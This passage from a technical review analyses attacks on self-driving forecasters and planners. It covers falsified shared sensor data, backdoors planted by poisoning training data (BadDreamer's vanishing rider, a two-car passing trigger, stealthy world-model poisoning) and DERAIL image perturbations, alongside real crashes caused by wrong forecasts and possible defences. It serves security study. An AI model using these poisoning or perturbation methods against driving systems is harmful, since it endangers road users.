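They then ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the ego vehicle perceived its surroundings, forecast motion, planned and acted 20 times per second. The vehicle used GRIP++ as its forecaster and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, as its planner.

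In the first scenario, a vehicle in the next lane appeared to move into the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. On average, it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within one second. That deceleration, about 3.3 m/s², is firm enough to surprise a driver behind but well below that of an emergency stop. In the worst case, the speed fell from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

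In the second scenario, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the ego vehicle's lane, and the attack made that vehicle appear to be outside the lane. The ego vehicle braked late in 4 of 10 runs. The time to collision when it braked fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5 seconds.

Late braking did not always lead to a crash. At 22 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 3 m, and a time to collision of 1.5 seconds leaves it about 9 m. In the worst case, however, the ego vehicle was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 seconds, or about 0.6 m, from a collision, which was too close to stop. The researchers show a run that ended in a collision but do not report how many runs did.

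Twelve and ten runs are too few for precise rates. The true rate of needless braking in such scenes could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%, and the rate of late braking from 12% to 74%. All the runs used one planner, which could not steer around an obstacle and used the forecast to judge what was ahead. A planner with a separate emergency brake might have stopped for the blocked lane, if that brake relied on the car's own sensors rather than the shared data.

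The researchers' proposed defence first selects the vehicles that could affect the plan. If the shared data about one of them conflicts with the ego vehicle's own sensor data, the defence compares what each car sent about that vehicle. It detected the attack in all 22 simulated runs. On the recorded scenarios, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of unaltered cases, it detected 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated data and about half in real traffic.

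The researchers leave to later work how the car should respond to an alarm. The car could reasonably ignore the shared data when it can see the other vehicle clearly, but sharing is most useful when the car can't see that vehicle.

### Crashes after a wrong forecast

In each of the following crashes, a deployed or tested car acted on a bad forecast, though none involved an attack. In several, replanning did not help because the later forecasts were also wrong.

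In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At roughly 19 m/s, the car was then more than 100 m away and could have stopped in about 30 m. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though they showed that she was crossing the road.

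The software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in an emergency, to reduce false alarms. The car had no working backup, because its factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off while the software was driving and the safety driver was not watching the road.

In March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. According to Cruise, the car had identified both halves of the bus, but the rear half then blocked its view of the front, so the software estimated how the rear would move from the path it predicted for the front. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late. The front half stayed hidden, so each new forecast could repeat the mistake. Nobody was injured, and Cruise recalled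 the software in 300 vehicles.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the two trucks were oriented differently. Waymo corrected the software and later filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

A more recent case involved an unoccupied robotaxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi's software predicted an approaching passenger car would continue forward, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped to give way, and the two collided. No one was injured.

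Zoox recalled 270 vehicles, and had updated their software by 17 April, because they could make an inaccurate prediction when another vehicle slowly approached from the side and stopped, according to NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the fault to an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds over 40 mph. If a forecast gives almost no probability to the other car stopping, the planner is unlikely to leave room for it. Speed also matters because a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop from 40 mph.

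An earlier Zoox recall covered robotaxis that, according to NHTSA, could brake hard unexpectedly when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. A forecaster that wrongly predicted a hazard could cause this, but so could an overcautious planner, and NHTSA's description does not attribute the braking to a wrong forecast.

No recall from 2026 is known to have resulted from a wrong forecast of another vehicle's motion. Two Waymo recalls that year concerned faults in how the cars handled the road itself. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for a flooded road without stopping, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It later recalled 3,871 robotaxis that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways, after at least 13 such incidents, according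 to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1 reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. If that is accurate, the main problem was that the child came into view late, because a forecaster has no recorded movement to work from until then.

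## Backdoors in networks that forecast and plan together

A separate forecaster produces predictions that engineers can inspect, such as a list of future positions for the van in the next lane. Many newer driving systems produce no such list, because one network turns sensor data directly into the car's own path, or into steering and throttle commands. Anything the network has learned about how traffic moves stays in its internal numbers.

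Backdoors work in these systems too. In September 2025, Chen and colleagues planted one that made a simulated car swerve when two other cars passed it at the same time. *BadDreamer*, published in June 2026, trained a video model to erase a visible delivery rider from its predictions, and in most tests the planned path then continued towards the rider.

### Where the forecast goes

A jointly trained network can still produce a forecast that people can inspect. UniAD, a research system from 2023, predicts the paths of surrounding vehicles before planning the car's own path, although training adjusts all its stages together. Other networks skip the forecast and score a fixed list of candidate paths for the car directly from camera images.

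A world model predicts how a whole scene will develop, either as video or as a compact description of the next state, and an action module plans from that prediction. In the system that *BadDreamer* attacks, the action module uses the internal numbers from which the model generates the video rather than the finished video, so somebody who watches the video is not checking exactly what the action module uses.

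A company can't calculate the average displacement error (ADE) for the van if the network never outputs its predicted path. A wrong prediction also goes straight into the plan unless the company adds a check of its own.

A backdoor in a world model can also reinforce itself. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) describes a last phase in which the system stores the result of an attack as genuine experience.

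### A rider who disappears from the prediction

*BadDreamer* attacks a system made up of VaViM, a world model that predicts front-camera video, and VaVAM, an action module that plans the car's path. VaViM receives four images and predicts the next four. Using recordings from nuScenes, *BadDreamer* edits an oncoming rider in yellow into the four input images but leaves the next four as the camera recorded them, without a rider.

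The attacker therefore doesn't have to fake what happens next, but does need permission to edit the stored video. Nobody could stage this in front of a company's test car, because a real rider would still be there in the later images.

The researchers fine-tuned VaViM on a mixture of clean and poisoned clips. They then froze it and trained VaVAM on clean driving recordings. The table shows how often the attack worked on nuScenes clips with the rider in all four observed images.

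| Poisoning rate | Rider missing from all four predicted images | Path continues when the car should slow or stop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

When the tests included clips with the rider in only some of the four images, the combined rate for the 5% model fell to 64.8%.

The 5% is the share of poisoned clips in each pass through the training data. The researchers edited 1,500 images, which appear in 2,613 overlapping clips, or about 9% of the 28,130 training clips. If the researchers edited the images in groups of four, an attacker would need about 375 short pieces of video, totaling less than 13 minutes at two images per second.

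"Transferable" in the paper's title means that the attack carries over from the video model to the action module, which had learned only from clean paths. The researchers did not test whether the poisoned data would also work on a different world model.

They attribute the unsafe paths to the missing rider, but their figures only partly support this. At the 2.5% rate, the rider remained in at least one predicted image in 13.8% of clips. The path was unsafe in all of these clips, because unsafe paths without complete erasure also made up 83.8 − 70.0 = 13.8% of clips. The rider may have vanished from enough of the four images to affect the plan, or the internal numbers may have changed more than was visible in the video. In either case, a company that checked whether a rider appeared anywhere in the predicted video would have missed these failures.

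An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor either. On clean clips, the best of ten planned paths had an average error of 37.2 for the unpoisoned system, 33.7 at the 2.5% poisoning rate and 33.8 at 5%. The researchers give no unit, and 37 m would be implausible for a working system. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the paths, so the unpoisoned model may have trained less well, making it a weaker baseline. The researchers report no path error for clips with the rider.

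Other road users also set off the backdoor. A rider in blue caused the full failure in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, compared with 12.5% for the unpoisoned system with the yellow rider. The researchers treat these lower rates as evidence that the trigger is specific. But blue riders and yellow bicycles are common, so a company that tested its car around ordinary cyclists might notice the problem.

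The size of the test is unclear. Eight of the nine rates in the table are consistent with a test set of 80 clips. If that is the size, the true combined rate at 5% poisoning could plausibly be from 77% to 92%. The definition of an unsafe path is also unclear. The researchers count a path as unsafe if it continues forward by at least 1.0, again without giving a unit. If they mean metres, a car braking at 6 m/s² from 36 km/h would count as unsafe, because it needs about 8 m to stop. The low rate for the unpoisoned system suggests that they applied another condition.

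All these tests compare planned paths with recorded scenes. The researchers did not run the car in a simulator, count collisions or test any defence.

### Poisoned predictions within the normal error

The disappearing rider is a large error that a person would recognise in the video. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tried to make a world model harmful while keeping its predictions nearly right. Their models predict the next state of a simulated robot or similar system. A planner tests sequences of actions on the model, then carries out the first action of the best sequence.

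The attacker first searches for a world model that stays close to the system's real behaviour but leads the planner to bad decisions. The attacker then alters the recorded next state in a small share of the training examples, so that ordinary training moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. The attacker chooses these alterations using gradient alignment, the technique Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used to choose their bent roads, and keeps them close to the size of the model's usual prediction errors.

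Hu and colleagues report that their attack greatly reduced performance in several sets of simulated control tasks. It also got past the defences they applied before, during and after training, although none of these had been adapted to the attack. In most experiments the attacker knew the victim's model and its starting parameters. None of the tasks involved driving, but the result suggests that judging a world model by its average error is risky, because a planner looks for the best predicted outcome, which may be one of the few predictions the model gets wrong.

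### Two cars passing at the same time

Chen and colleagues attacked driving agents that output steering and throttle but no forecast. Each agent receives 259 numbers, including its own speed, the direction of the next checkpoint and the distances to nearby vehicles. The agents learn by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded drives and a reward for each action to train them to choose actions that earn a high total reward.

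The attacker adds drives in which other cars perform the trigger manoeuvre. In these drives, the attacker replaces the ego vehicle's correct action with a sudden left turn or sudden braking, and sets the reward so that training favours that action.

A manoeuvre by several cars is hard to write down as coordinates, since each car has to be in the right place at the right time. The researchers describe it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when something happens. Two of its operators are "eventually", which requires a condition to hold at some moment in a time window, and "always", which requires it to hold throughout. For two cars passing the ego vehicle together, the specification is roughly

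eventually, between t₁ and t₂, car 1 is in region A, **and** eventually, between t₁ and t₂, car 2 is in region B,

where A and B lie ahead of the ego vehicle on either side. A shorter window forces the cars to keep more closely in step.

Software can score how well a simulated drive meets the specification. In the usual method, the score for "eventually" is the highest in the time window, the score for "always" is the lowest, and the score for "and" is the lower of the two scores it combines. If car 1 gets 0.3 m inside its region and car 2 misses its region by 4 m, their scores are 0.3 and −4, so the combined score is −4. The researchers let simulated drivers control the cars, randomized the cars' starting positions and speeds, and kept the drives that scored above zero.

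Drives that scored below −15 became counterexamples, in which the ego vehicle behaves correctly. Including them cut a poisoned agent's failure rate from 78–100% to at most 13% on drives that contained a similar but incomplete manoeuvre, such as a single car passing. The attacker needs as many counterexamples as poisoned drives, so the 10% poisoning rate understates how much data the attack needs.

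The researchers tested the agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on easy, medium and hard maps. The simulated car carries out the agent's decisions, so an error can end in a crash. The next table shows how often the poisoned agent failed to reach its destination safely, as a range across the three maps. An unpoisoned agent failed in 0% to 23% of drives.

| Trigger | No trigger present | Trigger, with a left turn implanted | Trigger, with braking implanted |
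|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass together | 0–33% | 100% | 100% |
| One car passes, another overtakes | 0–29% | 89–100% | 70–85% |
| One car brakes, another overtakes | 0–34% | 56–90% | 53–81% |

These figures come from the Coptidice algorithm. The attack was weaker against behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. On the hard maps, the behaviour cloning agent failed 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it, so the backdoor had no visible effect on whether the car arrived.

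The researchers do not report how well an unpoisoned agent handles the same manoeuvres. A car braking nearby while another overtakes could cause some crashes even without a backdoor. The counterexamples suggest that the manoeuvres alone are not the main cause, since the poisoned agents usually drove safely in similar traffic.

Smoothing the recorded actions before training reduced failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the implanted response was braking, but left them at 100% when it was a left turn. The researchers think a turn is harder to smooth away because it combines steering and speed. How failure is measured may also matter, because a car that brakes less sharply can still finish its journey, while a car that turns less sharply may still leave the road. Gradient shaping made no difference.

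Two cars rarely pass in step, but a large fleet would still meet this trigger often. The researchers found that it matched about 0.13% of passing manoeuvres in American traffic recordings from 2005 and 2006, which they regard as rare enough to stay hidden. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that are each passed 20 times a day, that rate gives 26 matches a day. If the backdoor responded to each one, the company would soon have a series of unexplained crashes to investigate. The researchers also could not restrict the trigger to one speed, and it worked from 25 to 80 mph. A trigger based on a single braking car would occur by chance even more often.

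### Changing the selected path without a backdoor

An attacker can also mislead an untampered joint network while the car is driving. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) introduced DERAIL, an attack on four networks that choose the car's path from a fixed set of candidates. One refines a small set of standard paths, and the other three each choose from 4,096 to 16,384 paths.

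These networks turn the camera images into a map of features seen from above, score each candidate path and select the one with the highest score. Suppose a safe path scores 5.1 and a path into the next car scores 5.0. If a small change to the image lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by the same amount, the network selects the dangerous path instead.

The selection jumps from one path to another, so an attacker can't calculate directly which change to the image would help. While searching for a change, DERAIL replaces the selected path with an average of all the candidates, weighted towards those that score higher. It then adjusts the image to push this average forwards, sideways or into sudden braking. The attacker knows the whole network and may change each pixel of the front camera image by about 3% of its range.

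The researchers tested DERAIL on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. NAVSIM simulates the ego vehicle following its planned path, but the other vehicles do not react. A scene scores zero if the ego vehicle collides or leaves the road.

| Network | Fall in driving score | Collisions before → under attack | Left the road before → under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 60% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
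| GTRS-DP | 80% | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 73% | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 40% | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% |

GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also score each candidate for safety, including the risk of a collision. These scores did not protect GTRS-Aug much, probably because they come from the same camera features that the attack corrupts.

Calculating the change took one to two seconds per image, which is too slow for an attack on live video, but a single pattern calculated in advance and added to every image still produced collision rates of 15% to 45%. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated a printed patch on the nearest vehicle. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. They trained each patch on the same recorded drive they used to test it and pasted it into the images digitally, so a real patch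 on an unfamiliar street might cause fewer collisions.

The attack depends heavily on knowing the network. Patterns designed against one GTRS network raised the collision rates of related networks by about 1 to 6 percentage points, while patterns designed against one network had almost no effect on networks with unrelated designs. Blurring the images reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 44% to 27% in a smaller test but did not help the GTRS networks.

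DERAIL needs access to the camera feed, or an object in view of the camera, at the moment of the attack. The attacker in *BadDreamer* only needs access to the training data. If the result holds outside edited video, a person wearing the right clothes on the right vehicle could later trigger the failure.

### Is a separate forecaster easier to defend?

Keeping the forecaster separate lets a company check it by comparing its forecast for a van with where the van was two seconds later. The company can also replace a suspect forecaster without retraining the planner. With the poisoned VaViM, checking the forecast could miss the problem, because the plans could be unsafe even when the predicted video still showed the rider.

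But a false forecast can go unnoticed even when it can be read. Messaoud and colleagues and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues put their backdoors in forecasters separate from the planner, and most of the checks described earlier missed them.

A joint network can also have an independent check. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a filter that uses fixed geometric rules to reject the network's chosen path if it is dangerous. Like the emergency brake in the previous section, such a filter could assume that other vehicles keep their current speed, and it would share that brake's weakness against falsified positions.

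The argument for joint training is that a separate forecaster is a weak point because it represents each vehicle by only a few coordinates. In the collaborative perception study in the previous section, shifting positions by half a metre caused needless braking. A network that also receives the camera images might rely less on a false position, but the DERAIL results show that an attacker can then use the images to influence the car's path directly.

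*BadDreamer* does not directly show that joint training is risky, because the researchers trained the two parts one after the other. Training them together could make the attack easier, because the poisoned clips come from drives with no rider on the road, so the recorded car drove on. A network that learned its path from those clips would learn directly to drive towards the rider.

The evidence does not favour either design, because none of these studies tests a separate forecaster under the same conditions, and their failure rates measure different things in different simulators and datasets. Removing the separate forecaster does not remove the backdoor problem, since Chen and colleagues' agents had no forecast for an attacker to corrupt and still failed. A fair comparison would train both designs on the same poisoned recordings and count collisions in the same closed-loop test, with and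 without a rule-based filter on the final path.
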